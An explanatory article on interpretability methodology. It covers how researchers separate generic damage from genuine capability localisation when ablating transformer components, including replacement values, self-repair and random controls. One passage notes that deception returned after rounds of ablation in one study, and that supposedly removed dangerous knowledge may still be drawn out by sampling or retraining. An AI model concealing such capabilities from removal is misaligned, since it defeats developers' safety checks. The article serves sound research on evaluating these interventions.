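# Controlling for generic damage when attributing a capability to model components

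## Why can general damage look like the loss of one capability?

A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict how a text continues. In the process it acquires many capabilities, such as recalling facts, translating, doing arithmetic and writing programs, but nobody designs where in the network each one will sit. Researchers try to locate them by disabling parts of the network and checking what the model can no longer do. They may then claim that coding depends on a small set of weights, or that a given fact depends on a particular layer. Some of these localisation claims guide attempts to correct a model's errors or remove dangerous knowledge. But disabling one part of a network can also harm the whole of it, and a capability that breaks easily will then seem to depend specifically on whichever part was disabled. Researchers need experimental controls to distinguish this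 general damage from the loss of a capability that does depend on that part.

### Parts, interventions and measures

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer has several attention heads, which carry information between tokens, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block, which then processes each token separately. The units inside an MLP block are neurons, each of which outputs a single number. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) studied models with 2 to 4 billion weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Each model has between 234 and 1,188 heads and MLP blocks, and between 229,376 and 350,208 neurons. A component can be a head, an MLP block, a neuron, a single weight, or a direction in the activations, which are the numbers the network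 computes as it runs.

Attention heads and MLP blocks all read from the residual stream, a shared running total, and add their outputs to it. Each output can therefore reach every later component, whatever task the model is doing, so removing one component can disrupt others many layers later.

Ablation means neutralising a component, for instance by replacing its output with zero, and measuring how the model's behaviour changes. The choice of replacement value has effects of its own. Knowledge editing changes a stored fact by altering a small part of the model. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) examines the editing method ROME, which rewrites one matrix in one MLP block so that the model completes a prompt like "Paris is located in" with something other than France. Unlearning uses further training or editing to remove chosen knowledge while keeping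 the rest.

Researchers usually measure how much an intervention has hurt the model overall by using next-token loss. At each point in a text, the model assigns a probability to the token that actually comes next, and the loss is minus the natural logarithm of that probability. The average over ordinary text is the model's general loss. Perplexity is the exponential of that average, so a perplexity of 8 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens.

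### The inference and its rival

When removing a component destroys a capability, one may infer that the capability is located in that component. In *Structurally Different, Functionally Persistent*, Kum, Kim and colleagues (2026) set to zero 0.5% of the weights of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, choosing weights that mattered for code and not for general text. The model's score on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, fell from 62.8% to zero, while its score on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of common sense, fell only from 78.6% to 68.4%. The model seems to have lost its ability to code and kept its other abilities.

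The rival explanation is generic damage, meaning that the removal hurt every capability and C failed first. The same experiment does not rule it out. Perplexity rose from 8.29 to 15.25, and the score on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems, fell from 81.5% to 18.0%. Zeroing other weights of the same number and magnitude left coding at 59.8%, so the choice of weights clearly matters. But that comparison raised perplexity only to 9.43, and we would expect a model with much less generic damage to code better too.

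A model can reach this state without anyone targeting a capability. In *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024) zeroed a random half of the attention neurons (single values inside the heads) in Mistral 7B, and its loss rose from 1.89 to 2.49. This rise of 0.60 is close to the 0.61 calculated from the two perplexities in the coding experiment, though the models and texts differ. They attribute such harm to the loss of the information the neurons supplied and to the noise that an abnormal value adds to the residual stream. They measured only next-token performance, so their results don't show whether the damaged model could still write a program.

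Some researchers acknowledge this problem in their own results. *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) used language models to predict brain activity and found that ablating a core set of parameters made the predictions worse. The ablation also sharply raised perplexity, so the paper notes that part of the effect could be "global representational corruption".

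In other cases, the loss looks much more specific. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that zeroing five attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B cut GSM8K performance by about 41% and arithmetic by about 60%, while general performance fell by about 1%. Zeroing five random heads cut GSM8K performance by about 6% and barely changed performance on most other tasks. The 1% drop doesn't prove that the rest of the model is nearly intact, because how much a score falls depends heavily on the test's marking scheme.

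### Why tasks fail at different rates

If a model gets each token right with probability *p*, independently of the others, an answer of *L* tokens is entirely right with probability *p* to the power *L*. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) used this formula to explain why larger models seem to acquire abilities suddenly. The formula can equally explain why a model that is getting worse seems to lose abilities suddenly.

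| Chance that each token is right | 1-token answer | 10-token answer | 100-token program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.995 | 99.5% | 95% | 61% |
| 0.98 | 98% | 82% | 13% |

From one row to the other, every token is harmed by the same small amount. The score on a one-token quiz would fall by 1.5 points, while the score on a programming test would collapse. Someone who ran only these two tests would conclude that the ablation had hit the coding components, even though the calculation includes no coding components.

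Since *p* is the exponential of minus the loss, adding *d* to the loss on every token multiplies the chance of a perfect answer by exp(−*Ld*). In the table, *d* is about 0.015, a 1.5% rise in perplexity on those tokens. By the same arithmetic, the chance of a perfect 100-token solution falls by 41% if the probability of each correct token falls by only about half a per cent. The five-head result may well be a true case of localisation, but the small fall in general performance does not establish it.

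Real tokens are not independent, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge. One wrong token can lead to errors in the tokens after it, and many programs have more than one correct form. Still, when they tested models of the GPT-3 family on multiplication and addition, accuracy fell with answer length roughly as the formula predicts. When they gave credit for partly correct answers, performance improved smoothly with model size instead of jumping suddenly. But the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) lists tasks, including modular arithmetic and French-English translation, where performance jumped sharply even with partial credit.

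Work on compression offers a better test than any formula, because engineers who shrink a model are not looking for a capability. Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, removed layers either from the end of the model or wherever a layer's output closely resembled its input. This cut one Llama model's score on GSM8K from 79.3% to 0.9%. After retraining on answers from the intact model, a pruned Llama recovered nearly 90% of its original performance on classification tests but only 63.4% on tasks that required it to generate a solution. When they removed one layer at a time, losing certain layers made performance on mathematics and coding collapse, while summarisation, which also produces many tokens but can tolerate an odd word, mostly held up.

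Answer length cannot fully explain the drop in accuracy, though. Shrestha and colleagues also gave the models sums like (7 + 5) − 6 and checked only the first token of the answer. With a quarter of the layers removed, average accuracy still fell from 72.5% to 29%, so arithmetic itself had suffered. It may depend on those layers in particular, or it may just be easily disrupted by damage of any kind.

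Methods that remove nothing from a model provide some evidence that certain capabilities are more easily damaged than others. *Damage Predicts Recovery* (2026) compared six ways of compressing language models for finance, and all six hurt numerical question answering more than classification. Four of the six were forms of quantization, which stores weights at lower precision. Two of those did little harm, but the other two caused moderate losses that were again larger on the numerical questions. Quantization does not remove an arithmetic component, but someone could mistake this pattern of damage for the loss of one.

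The damage can be even more selective across languages. In *The Benchmark Illusion*, Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026) pruned half the weights of Qwen3-8B with WANDA, a standard method, and asked it questions in several languages. Accuracy fell by 1.1 percentage points in English and 21.3 in Swahili. A researcher looking for the weights responsible for Swahili might have concluded that these were the ones. However, WANDA uses sample text to decide which weights to keep, and the sample here was English. Using text in each language instead recovered much of the loss.

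General damage can also look like the loss of one capability when the comparison task is badly chosen and can't show harm. In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026), Huang used arithmetic as the off-target task, the one that the ablated heads supposedly do not serve. GPT-2 small already scored 0.0% on arithmetic, so no ablation could lower its accuracy, and by that measure arithmetic would always appear unharmed. Huang instead measured the probability of the correct answer, which could still fall.

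### Necessity, specificity and storage

"Coding is located in X" can mean at least three things, and people often treat evidence for one as evidence for all of them.

Necessity means that removing the components harms the target task more than removing comparable components does. Specificity means that the removal harms the target task more than it harms other tasks, beyond what generic damage explains. A component can easily be necessary without being specific. If every task depends on a certain MLP block, for example, removing it will wreck both coding and translation. Li and Subramani found this pattern in sets of heads and MLP blocks that automated methods had picked out for particular tasks. For most tasks the sets were necessary, but removing another task's set usually did about as much harm. In Huang's study, five heads in GPT-2 small mattered for copying words far more than random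 heads did, but the evidence that they mattered for copying in particular was weak, and weaker still in a larger rerun.

Saying that components store a fact is a stronger claim than saying that they are necessary for it and specific to it. Components may be necessary and specific because they read the fact out or pass it along, while the fact itself is stored elsewhere or in several places. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) found sets of parameters that were necessary and specific for a given fact in a given task, and restoring them brought back the right answers. The paper does not claim that these parameters fully encode the fact, since others may contribute. Hase and colleagues showed that edits can succeed in layers other than the ones where a standard tracing method locates the fact.

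A wrong answer also doesn't show that the model has lost the knowledge. Wen and colleagues looked at questions that the pruned model could no longer answer but could still get right as multiple choice. The first token of the correct answer typically ranked third or fourth among about 150,000 candidates. Across languages, the share of questions that the model got right with its single most likely answer fell from 46.9% to 37.8%, but the share with at least one right answer in ten random samples fell only from 57.0% to 56.3%. Smaller models of the same family did worse and often failed the multiple-choice version too, so pruning can probably erase knowledge as well as make it harder to retrieve.

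The distinction matters for model editing because changing a matrix that many tasks share may correct one fact but disrupt much else. It matters more for dangerous capabilities. Suppose a developer ablates some components and the model can no longer write a long synthesis procedure for a toxin. If the cause was generic damage, the model is worse overall, and the knowledge may still come out through short questions, repeated sampling or a little retraining. *Cyclic Ablation* (2025) reports a similar result for deception, which returned after each round of ablation and recovery while the model's general language ability steadily declined.

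Researchers use four kinds of control to separate these possibilities. A random control applies the same intervention to randomly chosen components. A size-matched control intervenes on the same number of components or parameters as the targeted intervention, often in the same layers or of the same type. A magnitude-matched control also matches the size of the weights, activations or vectors that the intervention removes. A loss-matched control uses an intervention just strong enough to raise general loss by the same amount as the targeted one.

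## How much of the damage comes from the method of removal?

Each of these controls compares one removal with another, so its result depends on how the researcher removes components. Later components in a transformer still read the residual stream after a removal, so the researcher has to choose a value to replace the missing output. A poor choice does damage of its own, which can be mistaken for evidence that the component was important.

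### Four replacement values

Ablation methods differ in what the researcher substitutes for a component's output. Zero ablation uses 0, mean ablation uses the component's average output over a dataset, and resample ablation uses its output on another input picked at random. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, proposed a fourth method, optimal ablation, which searches for the single constant that does the least damage. They measure damage by the KL divergence between the intact and the ablated model's predictions, which is zero when the two agree and grows as they differ more.

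A hypothetical model answers "yes" or "no", and one of its neurons outputs 8 on five prompts out of six and 20 on the sixth. The odds of "yes" are even when the neuron outputs 10, and they double with each additional unit. The intact model therefore gives "yes" a probability of 20% on most prompts and 99.9% on the rest.

| Method | Replacement value *a* | In the example | Probability of "yes" | Average damage |
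|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 0 | 0.1% | 1.89 |
| Resample | *A*(*X*′), for a random input *X*′ | 8 or 20 | 20% or 99.9% | 0.92 |
| Mean | E[*A*(*X*)] | 10 | 50% | 0.27 |
| Optimal | the *a* that minimises E[KL(*M*(*X*) ‖ *M*(*X*, *a*))] | 9 | 33% | 0.22 |

All four methods destroy the same information, because the neuron's value no longer depends on the prompt, yet the damage varies almost ninefold. The neuron never outputs less than 8, so setting it to 0 does not simply turn it off. In the rest of the model, a value of 0 counts as overwhelming evidence for "no". The optimal constant produces a probability of 33%, which is the intact model's average over all the prompts and so the best guess without the neuron.

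In a real model there is no formula for the optimal constant. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, starts from the mean and adjusts the constant by gradient descent for up to 1,000 steps, stopping early if the loss on held-out examples no longer improves.

### Deleting information and inserting it

Li and Janson call the loss of a component's information "deletion" and the harm from a misleading replacement "spoofing". In their example, a classifier has two possible inputs and two labels, and relies on one component to tell the inputs apart. Without that information, the best it can do is give each label a probability of 50%, for a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69. If the researcher inserts the component's output from the other input, the classifier gives the wrong label a probability of 100% and the loss is infinite. Spoofing can also put a model into a state that no input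 would produce, where the replacement conflicts with other components' outputs and later activations become incoherent.

The damage from optimal ablation is an upper limit on the damage caused by deletion. Zero, mean and resample ablation already remove all the information the component carries about the input, and replacing it with a different constant removes just as much. A randomly drawn replacement is a mixture of constants, so its average damage can't be lower than that of the best constant. Any damage beyond that of optimal ablation must therefore come from spoofing. Some of the damage from optimal ablation may also be spoofing, since a component that always carries strong information may have no neutral value.

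Li and Janson tested all 156 attention heads and MLP blocks of GPT-2 small on prompts that introduce two people, such as Mary and John, and end just before naming the person Mary gives something to. The model should continue with "John". For the median component, the damage under optimal ablation was 33.0% of the damage under mean ablation, 17.7% of that under resample ablation and 11.1% of that under zero ablation. On this task, nearly nine-tenths of the damage that zero ablation caused for a typical component therefore came from using zero as the replacement value.

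The method also changed the ranking of components. As a reference, Li and Janson used counterfactual ablation, which replaces a component's output with its output on the same sentence with different names and so disturbs little else. The rank correlation with this reference was 0.91 for optimal ablation, about 0.83 for mean and resample ablation, and only 0.59 for zero ablation. Localisation studies usually report the top-ranked components, so the choice of method could change which ones they report. These results come from one small model and one artificial task, and the gap may differ elsewhere.

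The method can also change how concentrated a capability looks. Causal tracing, a technique for locating facts, corrupts the subject of a sentence, usually with random noise, and then restores one part of the model at a time to measure how much of the correct answer's probability returns. When Li and Janson used an optimal constant instead of noise in GPT-2 XL, the facts looked less spread out. They restored attention layers at the last token in windows of five, and the best window recovered 42.6% of the probability, compared with 20.2% under noise. Windows centred on layers 15 to 23 recovered 1.7% on average, compared with 7.0% under noise.

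### Self-repair

Spoofing makes a component look more important than it is. Self-repair, in which later components make up for a missing one, does the opposite.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) ablated the layers of a 7-billion-parameter model one at a time while it completed factual statements. They compared two measures of each layer's importance, both based on the logit of the model's preferred token, which is the score the model converts into a probability. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to that logit, and the total effect is how far the logit falls when the layer is ablated. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although it should be at least as large because ablation can also disrupt later layers. When an attention layer was ablated, a later one often contributed more, and late MLP blocks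 that normally lower the logit lowered it less. In the middle layers, these changes restored about 70% of the lost logit.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same thing for single attention heads on ordinary text. They define self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head adds 0.5 to the logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Self-repair occurred in many late heads across several model families but varied widely between tokens. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original contribution, so removing a useful head improved the prediction.

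Some of this repair is just arithmetic. Before making a prediction, the model divides the residual stream by a number proportional to its length, a step called LayerNorm. Removing a head tends to shorten the stream, so the model divides by a smaller number and everything that remains gets larger. If *S* and *S*′ are the divisors before and after ablation, and ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect, then

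Δlogit = (*S*/*S*′ − 1) × logit + (*S*/*S*′) × ΔDE.

Suppose the correct token's logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and *S*/*S*′ is 1.02. Ablating the head changes the logit by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21, so the head looks less than half as important as its direct effect would suggest. Rushing and Nanda attribute perhaps 30% of self-repair to this effect, which depends on the ablation method. They examined one head of a small model, Pythia-160M, on the tokens where it contributed most. The divisor shrank on 91% of those tokens under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation.

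A small drop after ablation is therefore weak evidence that a component is unimportant. This applies to control components too. Removing five random heads may seem harmless because the model did not need them, or because other components made up for them.

### Ablation as a dose

The word "repair" suggests that the model reacts to an injury. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the apparent reaction was there all along. They asked four models whether statements were true or false, and paired each statement with one of the opposite kind that differed only in the fact it asserted. Suppose a neuron outputs *A*(*x*) on a statement and *A*(*x*′) on its partner, with midpoint *m* and difference Δ = *A*(*x*′) − *A*(*x*). Replacing its output with a value *v* then gives a dose

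λ = 2(*m* − *v*)/Δ.

At λ = 1 the neuron has its normal value. At λ = 0 it has the midpoint value, which favours neither answer, and at λ = −1 it has its partner's value, so its signal is reversed.

For the imaginary neuron, we can pair a prompt where it outputs 20 with one where it outputs 8. On the first prompt, resample ablation gives a dose of 1 or −1, depending on the draw. Mean ablation gives −0.67, and zero ablation gives −2.33, which more than reverses the signal. On the second prompt, zero ablation gives +2.33, which makes the signal stronger than normal. A researcher who zeroes the neuron does not choose these doses. Mean ablation can also give a dose far from zero, because the formula divides by Δ and pairs with similar values can therefore receive very large doses.

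Ahmad and colleagues set the dose deliberately. In each model they found one or two neurons that carried more than half of the total effect on the verdict, varied the dose there, and measured how much other components supported or opposed the correct answer. Each component's contribution *E* roughly followed a straight line,

*E*(λ) = own + γλ,

where "own" is its contribution at a dose of zero and γ is the slope. Of 81 components that the intervention could reach, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. A component with a negative slope works against the main neurons' signal while the signal is present, and works against it less as the signal weakens. Lines fitted at three doses also predicted the results at two doses in between, explaining 65% to 91% of the variance depending on the model.

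A true backup, one that switches on only when the signal is lost, should produce a flat line followed by a rise. The straight lines suggest instead that these components were already opposing the signal in the intact model, and that ablation removed this opposition. But nearly all the evidence comes from one task with a one-word answer. The main additional test was the name-completion task in GPT-2 small, where seven of the ten heads within reach followed the same rule, all with negative slopes.

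Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found related behaviour without ablating anything. In five of seven model families, layers tended to cancel part of what the previous layer had added. The average cosine similarity between the outputs of neighbouring layers was about −0.2, whereas unrelated outputs would give roughly zero. The pattern was absent early in training and developed later. This cancellation can't explain all self-repair, because GPT-2 shows self-repair without it, but it suggests that opposition between components is a normal part of how many models work.

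If Ahmad and colleagues are right, an ablation measures a component's contribution together with whatever normally opposes it, and the strength of the ablation varies between prompts and between components. Two studies could then reach different conclusions about the same head even if both were done correctly.

### Checking a result with a second method

The strongest check is to repeat the experiment with a different replacement value. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* did this for the five mathematics heads in Llama-3.1-8B. Mean ablation lowered accuracy by 36.3 percentage points on GSM8K and 55.4 on arithmetic, compared with about 41 and 60 under zero ablation, and general performance again fell by about 1 point. The heads were found using zero ablation, so a somewhat smaller effect under another method is unsurprising. Most of the drop remained,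 which is good evidence that the zeros did not cause it. But the paper gives no figures for random heads under mean ablation, so the mean-ablation result lacks its own control.

Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026) ran a similar check in *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, with less reassuring results. They zeroed weights in different parts of small language models and compared the resulting language errors. In one model they also tried replacing the weights with the average of the whole matrix, of each row or of each column. The whole-matrix average gave results similar to zeroing, but the replacement values were only 0.2% as large as the weights they replaced, so the two interventions were nearly the same. Row averages were 2.5% as large and column averages 4.9%. With these, the difference between damaging attention and damaging MLP blocks matched the zero-ablation pattern much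 less well (a cosine similarity of about 0.4, compared with 0.81 for the whole-matrix average). Averaging weights also differs from mean ablation of an output, because if the average weight is close to zero, the matrix's output will be too, however large it normally is.

### Consequences for controls

A targeted ablation and its control must use the same method. If a researcher zeroed the target heads but replaced the random heads with their means, the target heads could look special only because zeroing does more damage.

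Ablating the target and random components with the same method doesn't guarantee that both are disturbed equally. Zeroing a neuron that normally outputs about 10 is a much larger disturbance than zeroing one that stays close to 0. If the target components have larger outputs than the random ones, zero ablation will exaggerate the difference between their effects. Repeating both ablations with means or optimal constants instead of zeros would reveal some of this bias.

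A harsh method can also hide a real difference between components. In the example, zeroing the neuron did 1.89 of damage, of which at least 1.67 was spoofing. Suppose a control neuron's information is worth only 0.02, and zeroing it adds the same 1.67. The measured damage is then 1.89 for the target and 1.69 for the control, although the target's information is worth eleven times as much. On a test scored by accuracy, both ablations might reduce the model's score to zero, and the test would then show no difference between the two neurons.

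Optimal ablation reduces this problem, but each control component needs its own constant, fitted with as much effort as the target's. A constant fitted on data from the target task limits the damage on that task and may do more harm on others, which would make a specific component look less specific than it is.

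## What does beating a random control prove?

After choosing a method of removal, researchers must also choose which other components to remove for comparison, usually a random set. If removing five chosen heads hurts a task and removing five random heads does not, the harm can't come simply from the model having five fewer heads. But this doesn't rule out the possibility that every task needs the chosen heads.

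### Building the control

The simplest random control matches only the number of components. After ablating five heads, for example, a researcher also ablates many random sets of five heads to measure how much damage a typical set does.

This comparison can be unfair if the model has several types of component. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 attention heads but only 32 MLP blocks, so a random set of 20 components contains no MLP block about half the time. If the target set contains several MLP blocks, removing it may do more harm for that reason alone. A type-matched control contains the same number of heads and the same number of MLP blocks as the target set.

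The damage also depends on which layer the components are in. Yang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns*, added noise to one layer at a time of LLaVA 1.6, a model that answers questions about images. Averaged over all their noise settings, the model named 20.2% of pictures correctly with noise in the first of its 40 layers and 71.9% with noise in the last. A target set from the early layers is therefore likely to beat a control set drawn from the whole model, regardless of the target set's function. A layer-matched control avoids this by drawing each replacement from the same layer as the target component it replaces.

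To decide whether the target set stands out, researchers can compute a Monte Carlo p-value, so called because it relies on repeated random draws:

p = (*k* + 1)/(*B* + 1).

Here *B* is the number of random sets and *k* is the number of them that did at least as much harm as the target. Adding 1 to both counts the target as one of the sets. If the target were another random set, each of the *B* + 1 sets would be equally likely to do the most harm. With three random sets, the target would do the most harm by chance one time in four, so the p-value can never be below 0.25, however much more harm the target does. Nineteen random sets can give a p-value of 0.05, the conventional threshold for statistical significance, and 1,000 can give 0.001.

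### A worked example in GPT-2

Huang's study of copying in GPT-2 small used 1,000 draws of each kind. Each prompt lists four common words and then repeats the first three, as in "river table cloud horse. river table cloud". The model should continue with "horse". Huang generated 200 prompts and used half to choose heads and the other half for testing.

The code that Huang started from was meant to ablate individual heads, but it deleted a slice of the whole layer's output instead. In GPT-2, each of a layer's 12 heads produces a short list of numbers. The model joins these lists end to end and multiplies the result by a matrix called the output projection, which mixes all 12 together before anything reaches the residual stream. To remove one head, the code has to zero its numbers before the multiplication. The existing code zeroed a stretch of the same length after it, when every number already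 contained contributions from all the heads, so most of the intended head's contribution remained.

This mistake is easy to make because the attention block's final output is the obvious place to intervene. The faulty code ran without an error message but gave wrong results. Across the 144 heads, the effects measured with the faulty and corrected code had a correlation of 0.057, and the two lists of the five most important heads shared no heads. A random control would not necessarily have revealed the problem, because the same code would have ablated the random heads wrongly too. Huang's corrected version includes tests to check that it zeroes all of the requested head's numbers and no others.

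Accuracy on arithmetic, the off-target task, could not fall, so Huang measured how far each ablation lowered the log probability of the correct answer. This also helped with copying, which GPT-2 small did correctly 99.5% of the time, because the model could lose confidence without changing its answer. Before any ablation, the log probability averaged −0.83 for copying and −7.44 for arithmetic, equivalent to probabilities of about 44% and 0.06%.

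Of the five heads that mattered most on the first 100 prompts, three were in the first layer, one in the second and one in the last. On the other 100 prompts, ablating one of these heads lowered the log probability of the right word by 0.412 nats (natural-log units) on average, which cuts its probability by about a third. The same average for random sets of five heads was 0.029 nats, a cut of about 3%. None of the 1,000 random sets did as much harm as the chosen heads, so the p-value was 1/1,001, or about 0.001.

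For the layer-matched control, Huang drew three of the nine other heads in the first layer and one of the eleven others in each of the remaining two. These sets averaged 0.051 nats, and the p-value was again 0.001. Each draw had to contain five different non-target heads. If the code had replaced each target head separately, it could have picked the same head for all three targets in the first layer.

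All these draws took almost no compute, because Huang ablated each head alone and then averaged the effects of the five heads in each draw. Studies that remove several components together have to run the model again for every draw, which is probably why many stop at three or five draws. However, averaging can't show what happens when all five heads are removed at once, when other heads may or may not make up for them.

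The results so far show that the five heads are necessary for copying. To test whether they are specific to it, Huang subtracted the harm that the same ablations did to arithmetic, a task the heads supposedly do not serve. The difference was 0.139 nats, which means the ablations also lowered the log probability of correct sums by about 0.273 nats, roughly two-thirds of the harm to copying. For random sets, the difference averaged only 0.011 nats but varied widely, and the p-value of 0.078 implies that about 77 of the 1,000 sets had a difference at least as large as that of the five heads. Huang then ran a larger version, having decided beforehand to report it regardless of the result, and repeated the original study on DistilGPT2, a smaller relative of the same model.

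| Model and prompts per task | Harm to copying: p against random sets | Harm to copying: p against layer-matched sets | Extra harm to copying over arithmetic | Extra harm: p against random sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, 200 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.139 nats | 0.078 |
| GPT-2 small, 500 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.056 nats | 0.274 |
| DistilGPT2, 200 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.492 nats | 0.001 |

The heads beat both controls equally decisively in all three runs, but only the DistilGPT2 results gave good evidence that the heads served copying in particular. Someone who had run only the random and layer-matched controls could not have told these cases apart. Even the DistilGPT2 result rests on a single off-target task, which the model cannot do. Huang also used only zero ablation, so some of the harm may come from the zeros rather than the missing heads.

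### Choosing and testing on separate data

The p-value is valid only if the target could have been any set of five heads. That condition fails on the prompts a researcher used to pick the five heads that did the most harm. On Huang's first 100 prompts, no other set of five could have done more harm than the chosen one, so a test on those prompts would have given a p-value of about 0.001 whatever the heads do.

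If none of the 144 heads affects a task and the measured effects are pure noise with a standard deviation of 1, the five largest effects will still average about 2.2, while the average of five random heads will usually fall between −0.9 and 0.9. The chosen heads will look exceptional, but their average will drop to about zero on fresh prompts.

This bias was probably small in Huang's study, because the two halves of the data ranked the 144 heads almost identically (rank correlation 0.974). The bias is probably larger when effects are weak, the test has few questions, or researchers choose among hundreds of thousands of neurons rather than a small set of heads.

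Testing on separate data protects only against patterns that happen to appear in one batch of examples. All 200 of Huang's copying prompts have the same format, so a head that merely helps the model read lists of unrelated words would pass the test on new prompts as easily as a head that copies.

### More harm, equal harm and less harm

Some studies report that removing the target components does more harm than removing random ones, while others report about the same harm or less. In each study, the result depends heavily on how the researchers set up the comparison.

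Roll and colleagues found that targeted removal did more harm than random removal. They zeroed the key matrices, which help determine which earlier tokens an attention head draws on, in the first 13 layers of Gemma 3 1B. This made the model's responses 89% shorter. Zeroing the same number of weights at random barely changed their length. Zeroing the much larger gate matrices in the MLP blocks of those layers reduced the responses to strings of punctuation, while zeroing as many weights at random made responses about a third longer than normal.

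With only three random draws, neither comparison can reach a p-value below 0.25, though differences this large are hard to attribute to luck. A more serious problem is that the two interventions were not equally disruptive. Zeroing a whole matrix stops it from working, whereas scattering the same number of zeros at random leaves most of each matrix in place. The result also depended on the score, and by one measure the targeted removal was no worse than the random one. An AI model checked the responses for symptoms of aphasia, the loss of language that can follow a stroke, and found at least one symptom in 80% of responses after the targeted removal of key matrices and in 83% after the random removal.

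Yang and colleagues found that adding noise to selected units worked no better than adding it to random ones. They were trying to reproduce, in LLaVA 1.6, the errors that 278 people with aphasia made when naming pictures. In one experiment, they ranked the 5,120 units in each layer by how strongly each responded during picture naming. (A unit is one dimension of the layer's activations, with all the weights attached to it.) Noise in the top-ranked units closely reproduced the errors of 58.3% of patients, compared with 59.4% for noise in the same number of random units from the same layer. The best settings were the same in both conditions for 264 of the 278 patients, so the random units did not need stronger noise to do as well.

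This suggests that the choice of layer matters a great deal in this model and the choice of units within it hardly at all. But the experiments measured the share of patients whose errors the model could reproduce, not how far its naming declined, and two sets of units could do equally well on the first measure while differing on the second. Some of the similarity was also built into the design, because the sets were large. The experiments added noise to between 10% and 100% of a layer's units. A random half of a layer contains, on average, half of any target set, and at 100% the target and the control are identical.

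Random removal appeared to do far more harm than targeted removal in *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026). The study used Qwen3.5-0.8B, which has 6 layers with ordinary attention and 18 with linear attention, a variant that needs less compute. It compared removing every layer of one kind with removing the same number of random layers. The intact model's perplexity was 7.6.

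| Layers removed | Perplexity, targeted | Perplexity, random (mean of five draws) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 6 with ordinary attention | 625 | 41,154 | 66 |
| All 18 with linear attention | 268,337 | 1,748,920 | 6.5 |

The ratio of 66 comes almost entirely from one draw, which included the model's first layer and gave a perplexity of 204,370. The other four draws averaged 350, lower than the 625 from removing the attention layers. Most of the gap disappears if we instead average the losses (the logarithms of the perplexities), which gives at most 7.1 for the random sets and 6.4 for the attention layers.

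The first layer uses linear attention, so it was not among the six target layers, but a random set of six has a one in four chance of including it. Five random draws would all miss it about 24% of the time, and the study would then probably have reached the opposite conclusion. A type-matched control is impossible because the target contains every ordinary attention layer. Leaving the first layer in place in every draw would have made the comparison fairer.

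The ratio of 6.5 depends less on a single draw, but it is hard to interpret. A model with a perplexity in the hundreds of thousands can hardly predict text, so both interventions had destroyed it. Accuracy did not distinguish the two interventions either. It averaged about 20% over five benchmarks whichever layers Borobia and colleagues removed, and many of the scores were at or near chance.

This study also shows why a few draws with similar results can mislead. Three random draws of six layers each would all miss the first layer 42% of the time, and a researcher who saw three mild results might conclude that random removal is always mild.

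### Why most random controls are easy to beat

Most components of a large model contribute little to any one task. In GPT-2 small, ablating a typical head lowered the probability of the right word by about 3%. A random set therefore consists mostly of components that matter little, and ablating any set of important components will do more damage, whatever they are important for.

Suppose ten of GPT-2's 144 heads are needed for every task and the other 134 do almost nothing. About 69% of random sets of five will contain none of the ten, and only one set in 1.9 million will consist entirely of them. If a researcher picks five of the ten, ablating them will damage copying more than ablating practically any random set would, and the same will be true of arithmetic and translation. Each test would correctly show that the heads are necessary for the task, but a researcher who ran only the copying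 test could easily report them as "copying heads". Increasing the number of random draws from 1,000 to a million could lower the p-value, but it would not show that the heads are specific to copying.

Layer matching helps if all the components in certain layers are important, but not if a few general-purpose heads share a layer with many unimportant ones, as in this example.

Something like this may have happened in *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (Keng and Sun, 2026). Keng and Sun asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and a version of it trained further on medical text, to pick the definition of a medical term from five options. They ranked heads and MLP blocks by how well each one's output pointed to the right option, then zeroed the top-ranked ones together. After 20 removals, accuracy had fallen from 76.1% and 74.1% to 20% in both models, the level of guessing. Random removals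 lowered accuracy much more gradually.

The top 20 components are clearly necessary for this test, but they may not store or process medical vocabulary. Two of the four strongest were in the last three of the model's 32 layers, and Keng and Sun suggest that late components may format answers. A component that turns the model's choice into the letter "C" is necessary for any multiple-choice test, so removing it would also lower the score on a history quiz more than removing random components would.

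Failing to beat a random control can be equally uninformative. In a second test, the models had to judge whether a word was being used as jargon. Removing the top-ranked components did little harm, about as little as removing random ones. Keng and Sun infer that this task draws on many components at once. But before any removal, the general-purpose model scored only 58.8% and the medical one 53.1%, on a test where guessing gives 50%. Even a removal that completely destroyed the ability would have lowered these scores only a little.

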